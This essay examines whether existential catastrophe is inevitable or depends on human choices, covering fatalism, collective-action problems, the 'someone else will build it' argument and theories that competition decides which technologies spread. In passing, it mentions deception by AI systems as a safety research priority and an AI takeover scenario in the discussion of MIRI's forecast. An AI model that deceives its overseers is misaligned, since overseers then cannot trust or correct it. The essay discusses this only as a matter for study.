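# Whether Humanity's Survival Depends on Human Choices

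## What it means for survival to depend on choices

Since 1945 people have had weapons that might be able to end human history, and many researchers now think engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI) might be able to do the same. They disagree about how much anyone can do about the danger. Some think the technology will arrive and bring safety or ruin whatever governments, companies and voters decide, while others think the outcome still depends on those decisions. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because people use "inevitable" for several different claims, so the terms need defining first.

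### Existential catastrophe

The standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) applied the term "existential risk" to any threat that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The risk is the chance that such a catastrophe happens.

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord discussed his book and explained what it means for humanity to lose its potential. Humanity could still bring about many different futures through its collective actions. Extinction would leave only one, in which no human makes any further choice. If civilisation collapsed and never recovered, or a world dictatorship never ended, people would survive with a few poor options. Ord counts all of these as existential catastrophes because each destroys nearly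 all the value of the best futures realistically open to us.

Bostrom later sorted existential catastrophes into four classes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Humanity might die out early. It might survive but stagnate forever, well short of what he calls technological maturity (roughly, the most productive power and control over nature that anyone could feasibly attain). It might reach maturity in a form so flawed that most of the value is permanently lost, as in his example of a rich world where machines that feel nothing have replaced people. Or it might reach maturity without such flaws and then ruin its prospects. The two classes that involve maturity rest on a value judgement, so someone who sees no loss in the world of unfeeling machines will count fewer catastrophes than Bostrom does.

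Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that humanity will eventually go extinct, if only because the universe will run down, so extinction counts as an existential catastrophe only if it comes too early. Like Bostrom and Ord, she wants the term to also cover permanent tyranny and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. She adds that it need not be a catastrophe if other intelligent, sentient beings replace *Homo sapiens*. She also notes that philosophers dispute whether early extinction would be very bad, or bad at all, since some give little weight to people who will never exist, and others give priority to relieving suffering or to the interests of animals. We can mostly set that dispute aside, because we can ask what extinction depends on without settling how bad it would be.

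"Survival" can mean getting through a specified period without any existential catastrophe. By this definition, a permanent tyranny counts as a failure to survive, even though people go on living under it.

### From fate to the bomb

The idea that humanity might end by accident is fairly recent. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* summarises the account of its development by Moynihan, a historian of ideas. For most of Western history, educated people assumed that nothing of real value could vanish from the universe permanently. Aristotle thought humanity had developed and lost each art and science infinitely many times. Religious prophecies of the end of the world differ from the idea of extinction because in them a god ordains the end and gives it a meaning. In 1733 the poet Alexander Pope compared people to lambs before slaughter, who can neither know nor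 change what is coming and may as well enjoy the field.

Fossils undermined this confidence. The naturalist John Ray noticed that some matched no known species and guessed that the animals still lived in unexplored regions. Later naturalists accepted that species die out. Meanwhile, probability theory gave people a way to reason about events that had never happened.

Bostrom calls the first atomic test the first human-made existential risk. Some of the bomb's builders had worried that the blast might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom counts the test because the people who had to decide could not yet be sure. Risk in this sense depends on the evidence people have at the time. In his later paper, he illustrates this with a dark cave that is unsafe to enter until you know it doesn't hold a hungry lion.

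*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), signed by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others a decade after the first nuclear test, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might quite possibly end the human race, though none of the experts would call the worst outcome certain. It argued that humanity could either renounce war or put an end to itself. The signatories thought people could avoid war, but they thought it inevitable that both sides would make hydrogen bombs if one began. A peacetime promise not to use the bombs would not hold, they argued, because a side that abstained would lose.

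Bostrom repeats a report that the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped shape early American nuclear strategy, was "absolutely certain" that a nuclear war would come and that everyone would die in it. Von Neumann died in 1957, and no such war has happened yet. This counts against his certainty, but it doesn't show that the danger was small.

### Why most of the risk now appears to be human-made

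Bostrom and Ord both conclude that most existential risk now comes from human activity rather than from natural causes such as asteroid impacts. Their case has two parts, one stronger than the other.

The stronger part of the case concerns natural extinction risk, and it is mostly arithmetic. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) assumes a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so that the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the rate were 0.000069 (about 1 in 14,000 a year), the chance of lasting that long would be e^(−13.8), or about one in a million, so higher rates are very hard to believe. Ruling out every rate that would have given our ancestors less than a one-in-ten chance of lasting that long lowers the limit to 1 in 87,000 a year. Applying the same standard to the two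 million years of the genus *Homo* gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year.

Bostrom had raised an obvious worry about this calculation in 2002, which is that only survivors can make it. Most species like ours may die young, and we may be the lucky exception. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this possibility. If extinction rates were high, most species that survived long enough to develop science would have done so quickly, so their histories would be shorter than ours. When the researchers treated the arrival of scientific observers as a single chance event, the limits on the extinction rate changed by less than a factor of two. The limits fail only if observers need a long and nearly fixed time to appear, which the researchers consider implausible.

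No such record exists for human-made risks. In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Seth Baum (2022) uses a rule of thumb that puts the yearly probability of an event that has never happened in n years of record at 1/(3n). That gives about 2 in a million for 200,000 years, and about 4 in 1,000 for the 77 years of nuclear weapons up to his writing. The second figure is larger only because the record is shorter, so it shows that a large risk is still possible but isn't evidence that the risk is large.

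The other part of the case therefore has to examine particular dangers. In 2002 Bostrom reviewed his list of scenarios and judged that human activities produce the leading ones in every category. By 2013 he attributed the great bulk of the risk to future technologies, including advanced biotechnology and machine intelligence, but acknowledged that no rigorous method yields probabilities for them. Ord told Andy Fitch in an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog that human-made risk overtook natural risk with the atomic bomb, and his own estimates now put human-made risk more than a thousand times higher than natural risk. These are judgements, and others disagree. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly and reports that leading AI researchers are divided about the danger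 from AI.

However, the conclusion holds despite much of this disagreement because the natural risk is so small. A yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 is about 1 in 8,700 over a century. Anyone who thinks that AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons together pose a greater risk than that agrees with Bostrom and Ord that most of the extinction risk comes from human activity.

Baum objects to dividing risks into natural and anthropogenic ones. A disaster depends on the hazard, on who is exposed to it and on how vulnerable they are. People don't cause asteroid impacts, but they can deflect asteroids, build refuges or make food supplies more robust, and unless an impact kills everyone at once, the final death toll depends on what they do. He also points out that the survival of foragers and farmers over 200,000 years is little evidence of whether modern civilisation would survive a huge eruption.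 This weakens the argument from survival more for collapse than for extinction. It also means that "natural" and "anthropogenic" don't correspond well to "beyond our control" and "within our control". Astronomers have already found about 95% of the asteroids between one and ten kilometres across, while an arms race is entirely human and may have nobody in charge of it.

### Contingency, inevitability, determinism, fatalism

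Contingency is the degree to which an outcome would have differed if people had chosen differently. Whether a commuter catches the 8:15 train is highly contingent on when she leaves the house.

An outcome is inevitable if it would happen no matter which feasible course of action people took. Tonight's sunset is inevitable because nothing people could feasibly do this afternoon would prevent it.

Determinism is the thesis that earlier states of the world, together with the laws of nature, fix later ones, including human decisions. On this view, a cook's hunger, her habits and the contents of her fridge fixed her decision to make soup, but the soup is on the table because she made it.

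Fatalism is the view that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. For example, a driver is a fatalist about car crashes if he leaves his seat belt off because he believes he will die when his time comes, whether or not he wears it.

Determinism does not imply fatalism, though people often think it does. A cook's decision to make dinner can have causes reaching back to the Big Bang and still be what produced the dinner.

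### Three questions that people merge

People who disagree about whether disaster is inevitable are often answering different questions: whether somebody will build the technology, whether catastrophe will follow if they do, and whether anyone is in a position to choose. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, the United States and then the Soviet Union built the atomic bomb, but so far this has not led to an existential catastrophe.

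In a 2002 paper, Bostrom separated the question of whether a technology gets built from whether it leads to catastrophe. He was nearly fatalistic about the first, arguing that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to prevent in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. He was not fatalistic about catastrophe, because he thought people could influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order, so that vaccines and sensors, for instance, come before new biological weapons. He added that how far "we" have this power depends on how we define "we".

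Whether survival depends on choices also depends on who can make them. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that he does not think survival would be that hard if it were a single-player game. One player could develop new powers carefully and invest heavily in good institutions. But there are many players, and a country that holds back may watch others run ahead and create much the same risk. There could be a set of actions that would save everyone but that no one is able to carry out. This makes "feasible" ambiguous. Humanity could take a course that needs every government to agree, but no single government can ensure that the others will. Writers who disagree about inevitability often disagree about whether such a course counts as feasible.

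### Measuring contingency

A simple formula makes the disagreement easier to pin down:

contingency = P(survival | best feasible course) − P(survival | worst feasible course)

Each term is the probability, given current evidence, that humanity survives the period in question if people follow that course. For example, if the chance of survival were 95% on the best feasible course and 70% on the worst, contingency would be 25 percentage points. If the chance on the current course were 90%, people could raise it by 5 points or lower it by 20.

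A score of zero does not necessarily mean that the outcome is inevitable. The chance of survival might be 60% whatever people do, in which case the outcome depends on luck. Risks that nobody can affect cancel out, or nearly cancel out, in the subtraction. For example, Bostrom mentions a change in the vacuum of space that begins in a remote galaxy and destroys everything in its path. This risk would lower both terms almost equally. The worst course also has to be one that people might really take. If it includes every nuclear power deliberately firing its whole arsenal, the score will be high but uninformative.

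The phrase "on the evidence now available" matters because, in a sense, almost everything depends on almost every choice, a puzzle that Greaves discusses. Helping a stranger across the road changes who meets whom, and so who is later born, and might produce a tyrant a century later. But nobody can foresee such effects, and declining to help is just as likely to have them. On that evidence, survival is equally probable either way, so the formula gives zero, which is the right answer for anyone deciding what to do.

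The formula also works for a single actor, with everyone else doing whatever they would do in response. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of survival is 90.2% if one company behaves as well as it can and 89.7% if it behaves as badly as it might. The company then controls half a percentage point, which is consistent with humanity as a whole controlling 25. Ord similarly distinguishes the question "What should humanity do?" from "What should I do?"

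The amounts by which individual actors can reduce the risk don't have to add up to the total reduction they could achieve together. Suppose any one of ten companies could create the full danger alone. If nine are going ahead regardless, the tenth changes nothing by refusing, yet if all ten refused, they might lower the risk by the full 25 points. Even half a point matters, because if the catastrophe is extinction, a reduction of that size would save an expected 40 million of the eight billion people now alive.

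"Survival is likely" and "survival depends on us" are independent claims, because survival depends on us only to the extent that our choices change its probability. Foragers 100,000 years ago had a better than 99% chance of getting through the next century without natural extinction, even at the highest rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allow. That chance did not depend on the foragers' choices, because they could do nothing about asteroids or large volcanic eruptions.

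Survival can also be unlikely and still depend on a choice, as in a scenario from Bostrom's 2002 paper. A laboratory has built a machine that assembles objects atom by atom. Self-copying devices that could destroy the biosphere are much easier to make than any defence, designs for them are already on the internet, and other laboratories are close behind. If nobody intervenes, someone will eventually release one. Bostrom thinks the only option is to stop the machines from spreading until defences exist, by force if persuasion fails. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that humanity has a 40% chance of surviving if it tries this and a 2% chance if it does nothing. Humanity will probably not survive either way, but trying raises its chances by 38 percentage points.

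The odds of human survival, whether good or bad, don't show that effort is pointless. A forecaster who gives humanity a 95% chance, for example, may be assuming that people will keep taking the precautions that make the odds that high.

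## Philosophical arguments about fate, prediction and collective choice

### The Idle Argument

People were already arguing in ancient times that effort is pointless because fate has settled the outcome. Greek philosophers called one version the Idle Argument, because anyone who lived by it would do nothing at all. Cicero, in *De Fato* (44 BC, in H. Rackham's 1942 translation), gives the example of a sick person:

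1. If your fate is to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If your fate is not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Your fate is one or the other.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero adds that the argument works the same way without the word "fate" if it starts instead from the claim that "you will recover" has always been either true or false.

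Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the argument that calling a doctor is pointless if the patient's recovery is already fated. He thought that some fated events are simple, so if Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. Other events are "co-fated" with what they require. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, he is also fated to sleep with a woman, and if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he is also fated to have an opponent. In the same way, the patient may recover because the doctor comes, with both events fated.

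The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fatalism judges this reply exactly right, since you may be fated to recover as a result of seeing the doctor. On this reasoning, a fatalist about human extinction would have to prove that it will arrive on its day whatever anyone does, like Socrates's death in the example. The universe may eventually run down whatever anyone does, but a nuclear war is more like the wrestling match, because it can't happen unless someone launches a weapon.

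Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, objected to Chrysippus's reply. He argued that if earlier causes produce everything, all events belong to one web of necessity and nothing is in our power. Since something is in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. The modern scholar Keith Seddon, quoted in Classical Wisdom's *Fate and Free Will*, asks in what sense the patient exercised free will if calling the doctor was also fated. These are serious objections to the Stoic view of freedom, but they don't make the Idle Argument sound, since calling the doctor led to the patient's recovery even if she had no real choice about calling.

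Philosophers often use "fatalism" for the view that we are powerless to do anything other than what we actually do, which is closer to what worried Carneades. *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (Blog of the APA, 2019) argues that a reference article refutes the wrong claim, namely that human actions don't influence the future. But arguments about human survival are often about that claim, so "fatalism" here still means the view that human actions don't influence the future.

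Bledin's *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals* examines a modern version of the Idle Argument, set during an air raid. Either you are going to be killed or you aren't. If you are, going to the shelter won't help, and if you aren't, you don't need it. So you are better off staying where you are.

Suppose that 10% of people who stay at home die, but only 1% of those who go to a shelter do. If surviving is worth 1,000 points and walking to the shelter subtracts 1, staying at home is worth 900 points on average and going to the shelter is worth 989. Yet among the people who die, those who stayed at home are 1 point ahead, and the same is true among the survivors. The argument for staying at home compares only people who meet the same end, so it leaves out the whole benefit of the shelter, which is to make death less likely. People make the same mistake when they argue that work on safety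 is wasted if humanity is doomed and unnecessary if it isn't.

### Avoiding harm in a deterministic world

The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further than Chrysippus, arguing in *Freedom Evolves* (2003) that even if only one future is physically possible, not everything in it is inevitable. Steward's *Determinism and Inevitability* (2006) reconstructs and criticises his argument.

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It is played on a grid of cells that are either on or off, and each cell has eight neighbours. If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell is on next. Otherwise it is off next. The starting pattern and these rules determine everything that follows. Yet some patterns, called gliders, move across the grid, and others, called eaters, destroy gliders that run into them, then repair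 themselves. Enthusiasts design patterns that can survive such collisions.

Dennett argues that some deterministic worlds contain things that avoid harm. Whatever they avoid was avoidable, so not everything in those worlds is inevitable. He imagines an opponent objecting that real avoidance means changing what was going to happen. Dennett replies that when someone ducks a baseball, the ball was never going to hit him, because seeing it made him duck.

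Steward thinks this proves less than Dennett wanted. Everyone agrees that the blow that never landed was avoidable, but the question is whether what did happen was inevitable. To show that it wasn't, Dennett has to say that things could have gone differently, which he explains by looking at situations slightly unlike the real one. For example, he says the philosopher J. L. Austin could have holed a short putt that he missed, because in some very similar situations he does hole it. Steward replies that if we hold the conditions exactly fixed, determinism still makes the miss inevitable in a clear sense, and this may be the sense that troubles people about freedom. In her own view, "he could have holed it" describes an ability that Austin really had that day.

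The dispute matters for free will and perhaps for blame, but much less for survival. To find out whether a catastrophe would happen under every feasible course of action, we have to compare different courses, so we can't hold everything fixed. For example, an engineer can know that a second sensor will catch some of an early-warning system's false alarms without knowing whether determinism is true.

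### From causing a risk to preventing it

If most existential risk comes from human activity, as Bostrom and Ord argue, it is tempting to conclude that people can prevent it. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Human acts produce these risks.
2. Each person who performs such an act could decline to.
3. So people could all decline.
4. If they all declined, the risks would not exist.
5. So people can prevent the risks.

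One problem is that the argument applies only to acts people have not yet performed, such as building more warheads or launching them. No one can now undo the discovery of nuclear fission, just as a hiker who pushes a boulder off a hilltop can't stop it halfway down.

The weakest step is from 2 to 3. A group may not be able to do together what each member can do alone. Any one of four people can leave through a narrow door, but all four can't leave at once. Declining to build something is easier, since ten companies could all stop on the same day without getting in each other's way. But each company controls only its own decision, so none of them can choose that all ten stop.

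As a result, people's individual choices can add up to an outcome that nobody chose. Suppose that ten laboratories each run one experiment a year, and that each experiment has a 1% chance of releasing a deadly pathogen. Each director considers that risk acceptable. Over ten years the laboratories run 100 experiments, and the chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, which no director chose. If one director closes her laboratory at the start, the other nine still run 90 experiments, and the chance only falls to about 60%.

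A regulator with authority over all ten laboratories could choose the total, and the directors could too if they were able to make and enforce a joint decision. Whether people can prevent a risk therefore depends partly on how they are organised.

### Whether humanity can act

People often say that humanity must decide what to do about a danger, as if it were an agent. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents. On their account, an agent has beliefs and aims, and acts on its beliefs to pursue its aims. A company, a court or a state can be an agent in this sense, but it needs procedures that keep its judgements consistent, and majority voting doesn't guarantee consistency.

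Suppose a three-member board will approve an experiment only if it is both useful and safe. Ana thinks it is both. Ben thinks it is useful but unsafe, and Chloe thinks it is safe but useless. A majority thinks the experiment is useful and a majority thinks it is safe, yet a majority votes against approving it. The board needs a rule for such cases. If, for example, it votes separately on usefulness and safety and bases its decision on the results, it will approve an experiment that two of its three members oppose. List and Pettit take results like this to show that a group's judgements can't always be inferred from those of its members.

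Humanity has no such procedure for most purposes. No institution both forms judgements on everyone's behalf and can make people act on them. The United Nations General Assembly votes on many questions but can mostly only make recommendations. By List and Pettit's test, humanity is therefore not an agent today, though it could perhaps become one.

In *What 'We'?* (2015), the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith argues that ascribing obligations to uncoordinated groups of people is mistaken and unhelpful. Hearing that "we" ought to solve a problem does little to help someone who can't solve it alone decide what to do. Stephanie Collins's *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013) offers an alternative, which is that individuals can have duties to take steps towards forming an organised group where none exists. On this view, "humanity ought to prevent nuclear war" is shorthand for many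 separate duties, such as a diplomat's duty to propose talks and a voter's duty to support them.

The task may be easier than this suggests. Preventing a danger requires joint action by those who could create it, or by those who control something they need, rather than by all eight billion people acting as one agent. Nine states have nuclear weapons. The blog essay *On Inevitability* points out that building the most advanced AI costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and counts only two companies at the frontier. Adding Google and the leading Chinese developers still leaves a short list. Engineered pathogens may be a harder case, since many more people could acquire the necessary skills and equipment.

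### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

Even when only a few actors are involved, each can cite the others as a reason to continue. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI. Its essay *The Problem* (2025) acknowledges that cautious projects may stop voluntarily, but that this won't prevent incautious ones from continuing. Some people conclude that stopping achieves nothing, and the AI start-up Mechanize has defended its work with a similar argument.

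Suppose a company is about to build an AI system with a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If the company refuses, there is a 90% chance that another company will build an equally dangerous system instead. The risk is 10% if the first company builds the system and 0.9 × 10% = 9% if it refuses. Refusing still lowers the risk by one percentage point, though it would lower it by ten if no other company would build such a system.

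The replacement would probably also arrive later. Suppose it takes two more years, and each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining danger. The replacement system then has an 8.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the overall risk after a refusal is 0.9 × 8.1%, or about 7.3%. In this example, the delay reduces the risk more than the chance that nobody steps in does. Even if no one did any research, everybody would get two more years before the danger arrived. *On Inevitability* compares people who ignore this to someone who reasons that he will die someday, so he might as well die today. But delay also postpones whatever good the system would do, and rivals might spend the two years buying more computers rather than making their systems safer.

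The replacement could also be more or less careful than the original company. The table gives the overall risk if the original company refuses, for comparison with the 10% risk if it builds.

| Danger of the replacement system without extra research | Overall risk if it arrives at once | Overall risk if it arrives two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (more careful) | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| 10% (equally careful) | 9.0% | 7.3% |
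| 15% (less careful) | 13.5% | 10.9% |

In the bottom row, refusing makes things worse. If there is no delay, the replacement system only has to be slightly more dangerous than the original, at a little over 11%, for refusal to increase the risk. This is the best version of the replacement argument. A company that believes its rivals are reckless can make it in good faith, but every company can believe this about the others.

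The bottom row also assumes that the careless company stays out if the careful one builds first. If the careless company has a 90% chance of building its system immediately, whether or not the careful one builds, the world may face both dangers. Assuming the dangers are independent, the risk is 1 − (0.90 × 0.865), or about 22%, if the careful company builds and 13.5% if it refuses. Building first therefore reduces the risk only if the careful company also stops the careless one or makes its system less dangerous.

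MIRI thinks that, with anything like current methods, the builder's care would make almost no difference. In its essay, it predicts that everyone will die whether a company or an army builds superintelligence, in a democracy or a dictatorship. If that is right, a careful company could not offer a safer system, so the strongest version of the replacement argument fails. Much of the disagreement about whether a safety-minded company should join the race is about how much safer its system would be and whether building it would restrain anyone else.

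The replacement argument can sometimes justify an act by its effects, but it excuses less than people tend to think. If a man pockets a wallet he finds on a bench because the next passer-by would have taken it, he still has to give it back. A company that relies on the argument still has reason to build as safely as it can and to support rules that would bind its rivals, because both would lower the risk even if another company were certain to take its place. If ten companies each build because the other nine will, each may be right about the others, but together they have created the situation they use as an excuse.

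The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that consequences alone settle what a person should do. In 1973 he imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague can get him a job researching them, and if George refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take it. Someone who counts only consequences will probably tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do.

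### Predicting one's own decisions

The 90% in the example is a prediction about other companies. It is less clear whether a company's directors can also put a probability on their own decision while they are still making it.

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that people can't assign probabilities to their own choices while they are still deciding. One argument for his view assumes that a person's probabilities show in the bets she would accept. Suppose that Maria is choosing between tea and coffee, slightly prefers coffee, and puts the chance that she will choose tea at 30%. She should then think 30p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if she chooses tea. But once she has the ticket, she can choose tea and make 70p. She should therefore be willing to pay much more than 30p, so the price she would pay doesn't measure how likely she thought tea was. Levi also argued that if someone is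 certain she won't do something, it isn't one of her options, so a person who could already predict that she would choose rationally would have nothing left to decide.

Critics think this argument proves too much. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Wlodek Rabinowicz replies that the betting argument shows a problem with using bets to measure belief, not that the belief is missing. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) defends the ordinary view that people can estimate what they will do while they are still deciding. A smoker who has failed to quit nine times has good evidence about her tenth attempt, and it would be odd if she had to forget that evidence to try again.

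The critics seem right that such estimates are possible, but Levi's view contains a useful warning that an estimate of what you will do is not a reason to do it. A journalist may reasonably report a 90% chance that a company will release a dangerous system. But if the company's directors treat that figure as a fact they must adapt to, they have overlooked that the decision is theirs.

Both sides can agree that people may predict others' choices and their own later ones, and that these predictions can be useful. The smoker can throw away her cigarettes because she expects to be tempted tomorrow. A company that expects to cut corners once a rival pulls ahead can, before that happens, give an outside body the power to stop a release.

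### When belief in inevitability fulfils itself

A prediction about other people can also help make itself true. Suppose ten companies would all prefer to hold back, but each will build a dangerous system if it thinks a rival is more likely than not to build one. If they all start by thinking the chance is 60%, all ten build, and their fears come true. If they all start at 40%, none of them builds. The companies have the same technology and aims in both cases, and only their beliefs about each other differ.

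*Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) gives the atomic bomb as a real example. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. The letter helped lead to the Manhattan Project, which set out to build a bomb before Germany did, but Germany never made a sustained effort to build one. Fear of a rival's bomb therefore helped produce the first bomb, although the physics was already known and somebody might have built one later without the letter.

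*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a similar finding about AI policy. Bareis and Katzenbach studied policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable. They argued that this framing reinforces itself, because governments that have invested expect returns, and promises create pressure to fulfil them. The mechanism is plausible, but official documents are weak evidence that the language caused the spending, because a government that had already decided to spend would also have a reason to call AI inevitable.

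In *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, Kim Caspar Hecker (2018) argues that researchers on existential risk turn the future into a problem of using technology as well as possible. What is technically possible then becomes their standard for imagining any future. In that sense, he argues, they treat technology as humanity's destiny, even though they hope to change the outcome. If he is right, they may overlook some feasible courses, such as deciding that people don't need a technology at all.

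Predicting a disaster can help prevent it. If someone warns that a dam will burst and engineers repair it, the prediction turns out false because people believed it. The effect of believing that disaster is coming depends on whether people think they can do anything about it.

### Conditional and unconditional pessimism

An unconditional pessimist expects disaster whatever people do. John von Neumann, who was reportedly certain that everyone would die in a nuclear war, seems to have been one. A conditional pessimist expects disaster if people follow a particular course, and may be hopeful about the others.

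Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI are conditional pessimists, as the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows. "It" is superintelligence, AI that greatly surpasses people at essentially everything, and they want an immediate halt to its development. Their publisher, Penguin, says humanity is on the path to extinction but that it is not too late to change course. Soares explains on the book's website, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, that they speak so bluntly because they think society won't stop a suicidal race unless it knows the race is happening.

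Oldenburg and Papyshev nonetheless call this kind of warning "explicitly fatalistic". They discuss MIRI's essay *The Problem* rather than the book. They compare the essay with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance as fast as possible, and a statement of research philosophy from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on the harm AI does now. They compare the texts partly by how much room each leaves for human action. They acknowledge that MIRI sees a narrow window for intervention, but they object that it presents extinction as virtually certain without drastic action and treats a global "off switch" for AI development as the only way out.

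MIRI is not fatalistic by the definition used here. Its essay puts the chance of extinction at over 90% if governments don't respond aggressively soon, but also claims that a sufficiently aggressive response can avert it. If an effective worldwide halt would lower the chance of extinction from 90% to 20% (the second figure is invented), then choosing to halt would reduce the risk by 70 percentage points.

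The disagreement is partly about words. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, the technology researcher danah boyd (2024) defines determinism as "if x, then y", the idea that doing something makes a particular outcome inevitable. This definition covers any confident conditional warning, including "if you drink bleach, you will be badly hurt", which is a good reason not to drink it. Oldenburg and Papyshev use their terms almost as broadly. They find fatalism in both Andreessen's text and DAIR's, even though DAIR insists that people can refuse to build harmful technology. If "fatalist" describes everyone who predicts a bad result unless people act, the word no longer distinguishes people who think action is useless.

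Part of their criticism still holds. Someone nearly certain that everything short of a global halt will fail has little reason to consider partial measures, and may be wrong to dismiss them. One commenter on MIRI's essay, who thinks an AI takeover is about 35% likely, argues that AI of roughly human ability may exist for several years before anything far more powerful does. Researchers could study those systems, keep them under control and use them to work on safety. If so, the off switch is not the only way to survive, and the warning is an overconfident forecast, though still not a fatalistic one.

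Conditional pessimism can also turn into something close to fatalism if nobody can bring about the condition for survival. MIRI calls a worldwide ban "a large ask". If the chance of a ban were 10%, the same figures would put the chance of extinction at (0.9 × 90%) + (0.1 × 20%), or 83%. Someone who accepted that figure would still have a strong reason to work for a ban, since each percentage point added to the chance of a ban would cut the chance of extinction by 0.7 points. That reason would disappear only if competition between companies and states made a ban impossible whatever anyone did.

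## Theories that competition decides the outcome

A worldwide ban on a dangerous technology cannot work if competition will always drive somebody to break it. Several writers think competition is this powerful. Some use this idea to explain which technologies people build, and others to explain where civilisation ends up in the long run. An argument about one may have little bearing on the other.

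### Dafoe's account of technological determinism

The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed a careful version of this theory in his doctoral research and a 2015 article. As a student, he wanted to explain long trends, such as the growth in the energy civilisations use, but his department told him that this was technological determinism, a position no serious person held. Dafoe now directs frontier safety and governance at the AI company Google DeepMind, and he discussed the theory again in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation.

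Dafoe found that the label "technological determinism" covers a family of views, some of them hard to dispute. People can build their politics into objects, as the planners of Paris did with straight boulevards that let cavalry reach a riot quickly. Systems also gain momentum once people have sunk money into them, so a city that has spread out around the car is hard to make walkable. Langdon Winner, a theorist of technology, worried that people who keep inventing things could drift on a "sea of unintended consequences". Winner, Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul also took a bolder view, writing as though technology were autonomous and people served it.

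Later scholars, the social constructivists, responded by looking closely at how particular inventions came about. They found rival visions, dead ends and inventors who didn't know what they were making. Nobody had settled the bicycle's design in advance, for example. Dafoe noticed that, across the research, authors who look more closely at individual people are more likely to conclude that decisions and ideas made the difference, while those who survey centuries tend to find that choices were constrained.

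He thinks both groups can be right. Their dispute is like one among scientists who study waves. Some show that wind makes ripples, and others show that thrown rocks do. Then a colleague who has travelled widely reports that the water is always highest when the Moon is overhead. The others would be wrong to dismiss her just because they can't see how the Moon could pull on water, but she owes them an explanation. Anyone who claims that similar large-scale forces shape history owes one too.

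Dafoe argues that military and economic competition forces groups to adopt new technologies. Every group is free to ignore a new technology until one group gains an advantage by using it. The others then have to adopt it too or gradually lose resources to that group. This is Dafoe's reply to critics of determinism, who often say that technology only makes new choices available.

The effect of competition is rarely visible in close-up studies, because wars are rare and people try to anticipate them. A government may reform its economy because it fears losing a war, just as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing a plane. Dafoe's clearest example is Tokugawa Japan, which gave up firearms and kept its own way of life for about two centuries, until Commodore Perry's American steamships arrived in 1853.

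The theory explains a good deal, including why hardly anyone now lives by foraging. But it applies only where rivals can reach each other and the advantage is large, and Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. The theory gives us a reason to expect dangerous technologies to spread, but no way to predict whether humanity will survive. A weapon that wins wars will spread because groups that have it take over from groups that don't. Competition removes a practice when groups that avoid it take over from groups that don't. It can't remove a weapon that kills everyone, because no group would be left to take over.

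Long trends are a poor guide to such events for a similar reason. Dafoe mentions that Germany and Japan returned to their earlier paths of economic growth less than a decade after the Second World War. They could recover because enough people were left to rebuild.

In the 2025 interview, Dafoe doubted that people could change the broad patterns, but he was somewhat more hopeful about timing, order and design. He suspects that scholars exaggerate how easily history could have taken another technical path. A breakthrough in AI, for instance, can't come before computers are cheap enough, and it is unlikely to come much later, because by then any doctoral student could find it by chance. Within that window, people can speed up development or change what comes first. His example is the seatbelt, which somebody could have invented before the car.

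Doing this on purpose is hard, because you have to find two workable paths, at least one of them neglected by others, and foresee where each leads. The gain may also be small. Researchers worried about advanced AI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Dafoe suggests that without them the market might have produced it about two years later. He still considers safety research a very good bet, especially on problems such as deception by AI systems, which companies may have little commercial reason to solve in time. He joined DeepMind partly because he thinks a lot depends on who is present at pivotal moments.

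### Is the future of AI already written?

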